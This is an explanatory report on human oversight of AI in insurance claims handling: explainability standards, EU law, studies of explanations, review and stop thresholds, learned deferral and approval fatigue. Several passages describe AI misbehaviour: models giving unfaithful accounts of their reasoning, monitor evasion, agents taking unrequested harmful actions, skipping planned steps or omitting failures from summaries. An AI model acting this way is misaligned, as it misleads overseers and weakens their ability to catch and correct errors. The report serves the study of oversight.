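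### Where an organisation could set the threshold

An explainability threshold is the minimum standard an explanation must meet before a decision may be based on the AI's output. If the explanation falls short, a person could assess the claim from the beginning without the AI's recommendation.

An insurer could require a minimum fidelity score for explanations, such as 95% agreement with the AI on refusals. The supplier can test this before any reviewer sees the system and again after each update. Reaching 95% would show that the explanation describes the AI well, but not that anyone can use it to find a mistake.

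The insurer could instead require reviewers to pass a test. Suppose each reviewer sees ten explained recommendations, some of them wrong, and has to judge at least eight correctly. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing. But a reviewer who judges 80% of such cases correctly in the long run would fail about one time in three, because ten cases are so few. If the test required 35 correct answers out of 50, about 97% of those reviewers would pass, and almost nobody who guessed would.

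Passing such a test shows that a reviewer can judge recommendations that come with explanations, but the reviewer might do equally well without the explanations, using the policy and the photographs. To find out whether the explanations help, the insurer needs a comparison group that sees the recommendations without them.

### What European law requires

The law could also set a minimum standard for explanations. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The EU has postponed this duty along with the other high-risk rules.

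Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly and meaningfully what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. A customer whose insurance claim was refused may not be able to use this right, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include claims handling. An applicant for life insurance whose premium came from an AI risk assessment would have a better case.

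The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked the company that carried out the assessment how it had used her data.

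The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

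The judgment effectively requires an explanation to be somewhat faithful to the calculation, since a simple story that did not match it would not describe what the company applied. It also requires that an ordinary person can understand the explanation. For the claims team, a letter might say that the AI recommended refusal because the plumber's report gave no date for the leak, and that a dated report from within the policy period would have changed the recommendation.

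Having a reviewer may not free an insurer from this duty, even though the duty covers only solely automated decisions. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A customer could make a similar argument about an AI recommendation that reviewers almost always accept.

Article 13, Article 86 and the 2025 judgment set no numerical thresholds, such as a fidelity score, a pass mark for readers or a share of errors that an explanation must help reviewers catch. An insurer could give every customer a lawful explanation while its reviewers continued to miss 20 of the AI's 50 errors.

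### Whether explanations expose errors

The usual argument for explanations as a safeguard has four premises: the explanation is faithful to the AI, the reviewer understands it, understanding it exposes errors, and the reviewer overrides those errors. All four must hold for the same claim. Even if each premise held 80% of the time when the ones before it held, explanations would lead reviewers to correct only 41% of the errors.

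Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the argument on a model that was wrong for a visible reason. In their study, 457 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Each saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

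The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, outside the lungs where pneumonia occurs, so they were faithful enough to reveal the problem. Yet clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI and 9.1 points lower when they saw the biased predictions with heatmaps. The 2.3-point difference between seeing the biased predictions with and without heatmaps could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

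The accuracy figures don't show why the explanations failed to help. Clinicians may have overlooked the coloured bones, not known what the colours meant, or assumed that the AI had found something they couldn't see. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

A simpler explanation should help if understanding is the only obstacle. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested this in hiring. Participants, mostly students, decided whether each of 16 job applicants met a list of criteria. Three-quarters of the AI's advice was correct. In one experiment with 328 people, the explanation was a heatmap over the words of the résumé, and participants had 60 seconds per applicant. Some found this too short, so the researchers repeated the experiment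 with 143 people and no time limit. They then tested 320 more people, replacing the heatmap with bars that were green for a criterion fully met and red for one that was not.

None of the explanations helped people reject wrong advice. In the experiment with bars, people without advice judged 72.0% of applicants correctly, while people with advice judged 63.0% correctly when the advice was wrong. The bars also made participants more confident in those cases. This is particularly worrying for a claims team that relies on reviewers to ask a colleague when they are unsure.

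A readable explanation may fail to expose an error because it presents only the evidence for the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues tested this using beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions, with about 100 people in each group. Participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the beer and book reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, about as often as participants working alone.

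On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when the screen also highlighted words supporting the answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. They led people to accept the AI's answers more often, but not more selectively. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and admission questions they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

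Some participants used the highlighted words to skim. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the explanations helped them read faster. A claims reviewer who reads only the highlighted sentences in a file could miss an unhighlighted sentence that proves the AI wrong.

Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was less confident. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a recommendation is useful only if the reviewer can work out the right answer, and reviewers still had to catch the mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

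Explanations can also help people accept correct advice, as they did in the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, where the screen highlighted the words that influenced the AI. The highlights made no clear difference to how often people kept a right answer that the AI contradicted (72% without them and 69% with them). Advice with explanations raised people's accuracy by 2.5 points, while advice alone lowered it slightly. The gain came from fewer mistaken rejections, not from catching more AI errors. An explanation like this might suit a team whose main problem is its 40 unnecessary overrides.

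### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The most encouraging result comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may accept the AI's answer without checking. On this view, an explanation reduces blind acceptance only if it makes checking much easier.

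The researchers asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen also highlighted a path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a participant could find the mistake by following the path, without solving the maze.

The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and chose the right exit more often. When the explanation gave the same route in words ("left, left, up, right"), people had to trace it themselves, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as those without any explanation.

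In a small follow-up, the screen coloured the path blue after the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This supports the premise that people override the errors they see, at least when overriding has no downside for them. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, instead of one cent, also reduced acceptance of wrong answers, so the effort people put into checking depends partly on what they gain from it.

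Few insurance claims contain evidence as decisive as a wall in the maze. The researchers also designed the explanations so that every wrong answer had a visible flaw, which a supplier cannot guarantee. An explanation of a claims decision can still give the reviewer something quick to check. To check "Refused: gradual leak", the reviewer has to read the whole file. "Refused because the plumber's report describes corrosion", with a link to the sentence, takes seconds to check, and if the sentence describes a clean fracture instead, the reviewer has found the error.

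Even when a reviewer can check an explanation, the check covers only what the explanation mentions. Suppose an AI recommends refusing an insurance claim because it overlooked a policy extension that covers the claim. Its explanation might quote the exclusion correctly but omit the extension, so the reviewer could confirm every word and still approve a wrongful refusal. The insurer could require explanations to list any extensions that apply, which would give the reviewer a reason to look at them.

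### What newer studies add

More recent work has not removed the doubt about explanations. The systematic review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, and then with a heatmap added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the heatmap came last, even that small increase could have come from looking at the scans again.

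A favourable result can depend on which cases the researchers chose. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 100%. The study could show that explanations help people accept good advice, but not whether they help them reject bad advice.

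*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (April 2026) describes the research on explanations as mixed. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (October 2026) argues that explanations can work in simple or well-structured tasks, but that richer explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong. They may lead people to look for evidence that fits the AI's account of the problem, especially under time pressure.

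This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, where explanations helped only on the hardest task. But the large mazes, though hard to solve, were easy to check because the rule about walls was unambiguous. A disputed storm claim is hard to check as well as to solve. An insurer should therefore expect explanations to help more in deciding whether a policy was in force than in deciding whether wind or poor maintenance brought down a roof.

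### The reasons that language models write

A language model generates its explanation of a recommendation in the same way as any other text, and it can give a plausible reason that played little part in the result. A reviewer may take a fluent explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer when it is not one.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared a model's stated method with its internal calculations in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The company's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining two processes, one that estimated the total and one that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was clear, but the model had not used the method it described.

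In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave each model the same questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages should not be applied to current systems, but the method is still useful.

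The claims team could adapt it as a fidelity test. An analyst copies 500 old files and adds an irrelevant note to each copy, for example that a previous handler "had a bad feeling" about the claim. If the note changes 40 recommendations and the written reasons mention it in only ten of those cases, the reasons omit a known influence 75% of the time. The analyst should also run the unchanged files twice, because some language models give different answers to the same input.

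Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, those steps are more likely to reveal what it is doing. This gives some reason to prefer reasoning written on the way to an answer over a justification written afterwards, though either may be incomplete.

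Written reasons, even incomplete ones, might help reviewers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. They worked alone or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

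Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). They rated the AI's helpfulness about the same as the other groups, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasons helped doctors identify errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Doctors who saw the list followed a wrong top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasons. Doctors who saw a diagnosis with no explanation followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time.

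Part of the gain probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80% of cases. The advantage of step-by-step reasons remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. They found no significant effect when they kept only the cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, although this left fewer cases and removed those where the formats differed most.

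Spitzer and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision, and that unfaithful explanations give little help in checking it. An insurer should therefore treat an AI's written reasons as claims about the file. The reviewer can check whether the AI has described the plumber's report accurately, but cannot tell from a persuasive explanation whether the report determined the recommendation.

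### Testing an explanation on the organisation's own cases

Since results vary so much with the task and the format, the insurer needs to test the explanation on its own claims. It should compare the recommendation with the explanation to the same recommendation without it. Comparing AI with explanations to no AI would credit the explanation with the benefit of the recommendation itself.

1. Before the test, the insurer decides what result would justify keeping the explanation, including how many unnecessary overrides it would accept for each extra error caught.
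2. Software randomly shows or hides the explanation on each file, within each type of claim. Every reviewer works with both versions, so a difference in skill between reviewers cannot look like an effect of the explanation.
3. The insurer estimates the catch rate from planted cases and from a random audit of real files. The planted cases carry the explanations that the AI really generates for its mistakes, because an explanation written by the tester could make the error too obvious.
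4. A senior adjuster reworks the overridden files to find the unnecessary overrides, without knowing which version the reviewer saw.
5. An analyst compares the catch rates, false override rates and review times for the two versions, separately for each type of claim where there are enough cases.

The insurer would need about 150 wrong recommendations with the explanation and 150 without to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%. With 20 planted errors a week, that takes 15 weeks. Reviewers may also learn from the explanations and apply what they learn to files without them, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

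Here is what the results might look like for two different explanations, scaled to a week of 1,000 claims.

| | Errors caught, of 50 | Right answers overridden, of 950 | Correct final decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 (60%) | 40 (4.2%) | 940 | 1.98 |
| Persuasive paragraph | 20 (40%) | 10 (1.1%) | 960 | 2.05 |
| Key fact with a link to the source | 37 (74%) | 30 (3.2%) | 957 | 2.50 |

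The persuasive paragraph leads to the most correct decisions, so a manager who looked only at that count would choose it. It raises accuracy because reviewers accept more recommendations, right and wrong, and the AI is usually right. The small change in d′ shows that it barely improves their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and they accept ten more AI errors than they do with no explanation. With the linked fact, reviewers less often accept wrong recommendations and less often reject right ones.

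With the linked fact, reviewers let through 13 AI errors and make 30 unnecessary overrides, while with the paragraph they let through 30 errors and make 10 unnecessary overrides. The insurer should choose the linked fact if an AI error that gets through costs more than about 1.2 times as much as an unnecessary override. It should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model or the explanation format, because either change could alter how reviewers respond.

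## When a person should step in

An explanation can help only with the files that a reviewer opens. Reviewing every claim takes the whole working week of five people, so the insurer has to decide where to spend their time. It needs intervention thresholds, meaning levels of risk, doubt or error at which a person must review a case or stop the system. There are three to set:

- The review threshold determines which recommendations go to a reviewer. It depends mainly on how likely the AI is to be wrong about that claim.
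- The approval threshold determines which actions must wait for a person's permission. It depends mainly on whether anyone could undo the action afterwards.
- The stop threshold determines when to halt the system. It depends on evidence from many claims.

The same number cannot serve for all three. The insurer may only want someone to read the file if the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong about one claim, but may want to switch the AI off if it is wrong about 10% of all claims, twice its usual rate.

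### When a review is worth its cost

The review threshold follows from comparing the expected loss with and without a review. The calculation needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the AI's recommendation is wrong
- h, the reviewer's catch rate
- f, the reviewer's false override rate
- L, the loss when an AI error takes effect
- M, the loss when a reviewer overrides a right answer
- k, the cost of one review

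Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With a review, the insurer still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, p·(1 − h)·L. It also bears the reviewer's own mistakes, (1 − p)·f·M, and the cost of the review. The review therefore pays when

p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·M > k

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (k + f·M) / (h·L + f·M)

Suppose that accepting a wrong AI answer or overriding a right one costs €1,000, and that a review costs €10, or about 11 minutes of a reviewer's time. If Reviewer A catches 80% of errors and overrides 1.1% of right answers, a review is worth its cost when the chance of an AI error is above about 2.5%. For Reviewer B, who catches 20% and overrides 4.2%, that threshold is about 21.5%.

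The AI is wrong on 5% of claims. At that rate, reviewing every claim saves money with A but loses money with B. In a week of 1,000 claims, A prevents €40,000 of errors, introduces €10,000 of new ones and costs €10,000, for a gain of €20,000. B prevents €10,000 of errors, introduces €40,000 of new ones and also costs €10,000, for a loss of €40,000. A manager should therefore find out how good the reviewers are before lowering a threshold to make a process safer.

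The result also depends on what a missed error costs. The team in the example week caught 60% of errors, which puts its threshold at about 8%, so reviewing every claim loses money when both mistakes cost €1,000. The team's reviews break even if a missed error costs about €1,670, and B's break even at €5,000. The cost could easily reach these figures if an insurer counts the harm to a sick customer whose claim it wrongly refuses.

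The formula applies to yes-or-no recommendations, not amounts, and assumes that reviewing one claim does not delay another. Its most important assumption is that h and f are the same for every claim. They probably are not, because claims that confuse the AI may confuse people too. Suppose A catches only 50% of errors on storm claims and overrides 5% of right answers. A's threshold for storm claims is then about 11%. If the AI is wrong on 8% of them, a review by A is not worthwhile, but the insurer would conclude that it is if it used A's average rates. The insurer should measure both rates for each type of claim, and give storm claims to a specialist if A handles them badly.

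### Estimating the chance of an error

The AI's average error rate is a poor guide to how likely it is to be wrong about a particular claim. Many systems report a confidence score that could separate safe recommendations from doubtful ones. The hypothetical example below divides 50 errors among three levels of confidence and gives the weekly gain or loss from reviewing each group.

| AI's confidence | Claims | AI errors | Error rate | Reviewed by A | Reviewed by B |
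|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 7 | 1% | −€8,700 | −€34,800 |
| Medium | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | €6,400 | −€7,300 |
| Low | 100 | 30 | 30% | €22,300 | €2,100 |

If A reviews only the medium- and low-confidence claims, the weekly gain rises from €20,000 to €28,700. A catches about 34 errors instead of 40, but the insurer avoids 700 reviews and about seven unnecessary overrides. Even B is worth employing to review the low-confidence claims.

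The GDPR and UK rules on solely automated decisions may still require the insurer to review every refusal or provide safeguards, even if the calculation supports leaving 700 claims unreviewed.

The error rates in the table have to come from checked claims, because a confidence score may be badly calibrated. If the AI reports 95% confidence on 200 claims and gets 30 of them wrong, p is 15% for that group, not 5%. A language model may not give a usable score, but one substitute is to ask it the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) use this method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* and caution that agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. An insurer still has to measure how often the model is wrong at each level of agreement.

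Learning this is harder once the threshold is in use, because the insurer finds out whether the AI was right about a claim only if someone reviews it. Suppose reviewers check 20 high-confidence claims, find no errors and stop checking that group. If the AI is wrong on 5% of such claims, reviewers would still find no errors in a sample of 20 more than one time in three, and the insurer would never discover its mistake. The method that Saketos and colleagues propose avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the evidence, and sending claims to reviewers until the evidence is good enough to stop. An insurer could get similar protection by auditing a random sample of the claims that fall below its threshold.

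Rules about stakes and reversibility also belong in the calculation, but they change L rather than p. If a wrongful refusal would cost €20,000, A should review the claim even when the chance of an error is 0.13%. Confidence scores are unlikely to be reliable at that level, so a plain rule such as "a person reads every refusal of cancer treatment" is safer. If the insurer could reverse a mistake cheaply the next day, L is smaller and the threshold rises.

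### Systems that learn when to hand over a case

Developers can train the AI to choose which cases to pass to a person, rather than set the threshold by hand. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) named this approach learning to defer. In the simplest version, the model scores each case from 0 to 1 and has two thresholds. A claims AI might refuse claims that score below 0.2, pay those above 0.8 and pass the rest to a reviewer.

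Older methods, known as rejection learning, set a fixed penalty for each case the model passes to a person. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the model should decide only when it is at least 90% confident. Madras and colleagues proved that a fixed penalty is right only if the person's expected loss is the same on every case. In their example, a model is bad at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. Rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence. By the same reasoning, a model should pass fewer cases from a group if the human decision-maker is biased against that group.

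*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the best rule when all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert has no downside. The rule is to defer when the model's confidence in its top answer is no higher than the chance that the expert is right. Apart from ties, the review formula gives the same rule if k is zero and L equals M. A review is then worthwhile whenever the decision after review is more likely to be right than the AI's own.

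Mozannar and Sontag show that developers can waste the model's abilities if they estimate the two chances separately and then compare them. They describe data with two groups, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple model trained by itself on both groups fits neither well. Training the model and the deferral rule together lets developers fit the model mainly to the group where the expert is weaker. For the claims team, this could produce an AI that specialises in the claims the reviewers find hardest.

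*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later research that extended the method to predicting quantities and to choosing among several experts. An insurer with a storm specialist and a fraud specialist would need the second extension to choose between them.

The evidence for learned deferral comes largely from simulations. Madras and colleagues used partly artificial data because real decisions were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag simulated many of the experts in their experiments. To use the method, an insurer would need records of its reviewers' decisions on claims with known answers, and new records whenever the team changed. For a team of five reviewers, a table of error rates and catch rates for each type of claim is probably more practical.

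### When too many claims go to reviewers

A manager who learns that reviewers missed an error may send them more claims, which can make them miss more errors. Suppose the team now receives 2,000 claims a week, with the same mix and error rate, so 100 recommendations are wrong. Suppose also that the reviewers all perform like A when they have at least 11 minutes per file, but catch 50% of errors and override 3% of correct recommendations when they have less than six minutes.

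| | Files reviewed | Minutes available per file | AI errors caught, of 100 | Right answers overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 2,000 | 5.6 | 50 | 57 |
| Review medium and low confidence | 600 | 18.8 | 69 | 5 |

The reviewers catch 19 more errors by opening 1,400 fewer files. The drop in performance is invented, and a real team would have to measure its own using planted cases at different workloads. But a threshold based on A's figures for a normal week would be wrong for a team in a hurry. At the rushed team's rates, and with each review costing €5 because it takes half as long, the threshold is about 6.6%, so reviewing every file no longer pays.

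In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier deferral systems for assuming that people perform equally well all day. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 was typical. Their system tracks how many cases it has sent to an expert, so it can send hard cases while the expert is rested and leave similar ones to the AI once the expert is tired.

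On four sets of images, the system was more accurate than earlier methods at every split of work between person and AI that the researchers tested. But the people were simulated. Their accuracy improved briefly, then fell along a curve the researchers chose, and they were as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one. The result shows that allowing for fatigue helps if fatigue works like this, but not how quickly an insurer's own reviewers tire.

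The threshold should also rise when claims are waiting. Saketos and colleagues show that the best rule compares the expected cost of an AI error with the full cost of sending one more case to the expert, including the delay it adds for later cases. If a storm fills the queue and each extra review causes €40 of delay, k rises from €10 to €50 and A's threshold from 2.5% to 7.5%. A would leave the medium-confidence claims, with their 6.5% error rate, until the queue cleared. In the researchers' tests on medical exam questions, allowing for the queue made a difference only once cases began to accumulate.

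They assume that experts are always right. That sets h to 1 and f to 0, so the threshold becomes k/L, or 1% with the insurer's figures. This is too low even for A, and an insurer that used it with B would review many claims that B makes worse.

An AI trained on ordinary claims is also most likely to fail during a storm. The insurer should check a few recent storm claims before it raises the threshold for them, because p may have risen as well as k.

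### Which actions should wait for approval

Reviewing a decision and holding it until someone approves it are different safeguards. Suppose a reviewer would check an action in either case, and the insurer is deciding only whether the action must wait. Let u be the share of the loss that nobody could recover afterwards, and D the cost of the delay. Waiting pays when

p·h·u·L > D

With a 5% error rate and Reviewer A, a delay costing up to €4 is justified if the insurer could recover most of a mistaken €1,000 payment (u = 10%). A delay costing up to €40 is justified if none of the loss is recoverable, as when a patient misses an operation.

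This distinction matters most for AI agents. A claims agent might request documents, write to a repairer, update the customer's record and issue a payment. If each claim takes 20 such steps, the team's 1,000 weekly claims produce 20,000 approval requests, and five reviewers would have 34 seconds for each.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step in long chains of actions. It recommends that people decide at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For example, the claims agent could request documents without approval but would need permission to refuse a claim.

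The best available data on how people handle requests for permission to act come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the actions are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, and neither would a claims reviewer's 95% agreement with the AI.

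A coding study with planted commands is more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a normal request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

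This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, though it may overstate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who saw the dangerous command early, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Anthropic did not say how many harmless commands the check or the testers blocked in this test, so readers cannot fully compare the catch rates. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change, because it sells the product and users find it more convenient with fewer interruptions.

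Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model also graded the harm.

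Asking for approval too often can also lead people to turn the requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point told Claude Code to skip permission checks or to stop asking about commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Reviewers at an insurer that required approval for all 20 steps of a claim might look for a similar shortcut.

People seem more willing to challenge a whole plan than an individual request. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a safe plan because they want something else, but the difference suggests that people engage more with decisions they can understand as a whole. Anthropic's separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. For a claims agent,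 the reviewer could approve one plan ("refuse under the gradual-leak exclusion after obtaining the plumber's report") and then approve the refusal itself before the letter goes out.

### From approving to interrupting

People who stop approving each step can still watch an agent and interrupt it. An Anthropic report from February 2026 suggests that users shift toward this approach as they gain experience. In about 20% of sessions, new users let Claude Code act without approval from start to finish, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of the report.

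Experienced users may therefore be supervising differently rather than less. But the product required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may only have been adjusting its settings to their preferences. Users who review each action before it runs also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. An interruption may add an instruction rather than correct an error, so the figures do not measure how many mistakes users caught.

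Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can monitor agents well for long. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can read them. People who become passive observers lose track of what the agent is doing and find it harder to step in when something goes wrong, a danger Mitchell and colleagues summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Approving plans also has a weakness, since the agent may not follow them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A claims reviewer who approved a sensible plan might not notice that the agent later skipped the plumber's report.

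They recommend limiting what an agent may do without permission, verifying its work before consequential actions, and reviewing related actions as a batch. They do not conclude that people should go back to approving everything. Software can check whatever needs no judgment, such as whether a payment exceeds the policy limit. Someone should also compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw log, since the summary may leave out a failure.

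In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly treat oversight of agents as more than having a person in the loop. They divide it into monitoring agents in real time, steering them and auditing their work afterwards. The claims team would need all three, because a reviewer who watches an agent live cannot also check hundreds of finished claims.

The Singapore document recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. This is reasonable only if the evidence of reliability is something other than past approvals. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired people approve an agent's work, developers treat the approvals as success, and training then favours output that people approve easily. An insurer could create a similar loop by granting an agent more freedom because reviewers had accepted 99% of its actions.

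It should use audited results instead. An agent with an error rate of 2.5%, which is A's review threshold, would get through 120 randomly chosen actions without a mistake only about 5% of the time, so 120 clean audits are fairly good evidence that an agent's error rate is below the threshold. For refusals where an error costs €20,000, the threshold is 0.13%, and the insurer would need about 2,300 clean audits. The count also has to restart when the supplier changes the model, so few agents will qualify to make such refusals alone.

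### When to stop the system

The review and approval thresholds apply to single claims and actions, but a fault in the AI may affect hundreds of them. Gaube and colleagues include halting a process and retraining the system among the ways to intervene, and suggest automated warnings when important measures leave their acceptable range. Override rates are an obvious measure to monitor because the software already records them.

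A control chart separates a real change from ordinary weekly variation. The insurer works out its usual override rate, r, from a period when audits showed that the system was working well. For a week with n claims, the upper limit is

r + 3 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

With a usual rate of 5% and 1,000 claims, the upper limit is about 7.1%. If nothing has changed, the rate will exceed that limit by chance about once in eight years. A rate below the lower limit of 2.9% may mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking.

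Suppose an update raises the AI's error rate from 5% to 12%. Here is what the chart would show for a team of reviewers like A and a team like B.

| | Usual override rate | Override rate after the update | Alarm at 7.1%? | AI errors that get through each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team like A | 5% | 10.5% | Yes | 24 |
| Team like B | 5% | 6.1% | No | 96 |

The chart works for A's team, almost certainly raising an alarm in the first week. B's team lets most errors through, but its chart raises an alarm in only about one week in nine, when chance pushes the rate over the limit.

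Even with good reviewers, a steady override rate can hide a rise in missed errors. If a busy month cut the catch rate of A's team to 35% just as the update arrived, the team's override rate would stay at about 5.1% while 78 errors a week took effect.

The chart can also give false alarms. Reviewers may override more often after a storm because the claims are harder, even if the AI is no worse than usual on storm claims. A separate chart for each type of claim reduces this problem, but each chart then covers fewer claims and takes longer to show a change.

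The insurer therefore needs signals that do not depend on its reviewers' judgment. A senior adjuster could rework 100 random claims a week without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided, and count how often the AI was wrong. At a 5% error rate, the same calculation sets the alarm at 12 errors. If the true rate rose to 12%, the audit would raise an alarm for either A's team or B's just over half the time in the first week and nearly 80% of the time within two weeks.

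The share of claims that the AI recommends refusing is available at once and takes no extra work to check. If it is normally 20%, the upper limit is about 23.8%. An update that caused 70 extra wrongful refusals would push the rate to 27%, but one that caused 35 extra wrongful refusals and 35 extra wrongful payments would leave it unchanged. Planted cases do not measure the AI's error rate, but if reviewers began to catch fewer of them, the manager would know that an override chart with no alarms is weak evidence that the AI is working well. Mitchell and colleagues make the related point that audits and planted errors keep working as the overseer's judgment declines.

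Under Claude Code's stop rule, the software returns to manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress. The switch is automatic, but it then relies on a user who may be tired to approve actions. The claims team should have its software pause the affected decisions instead of sending them all to the same reviewers.

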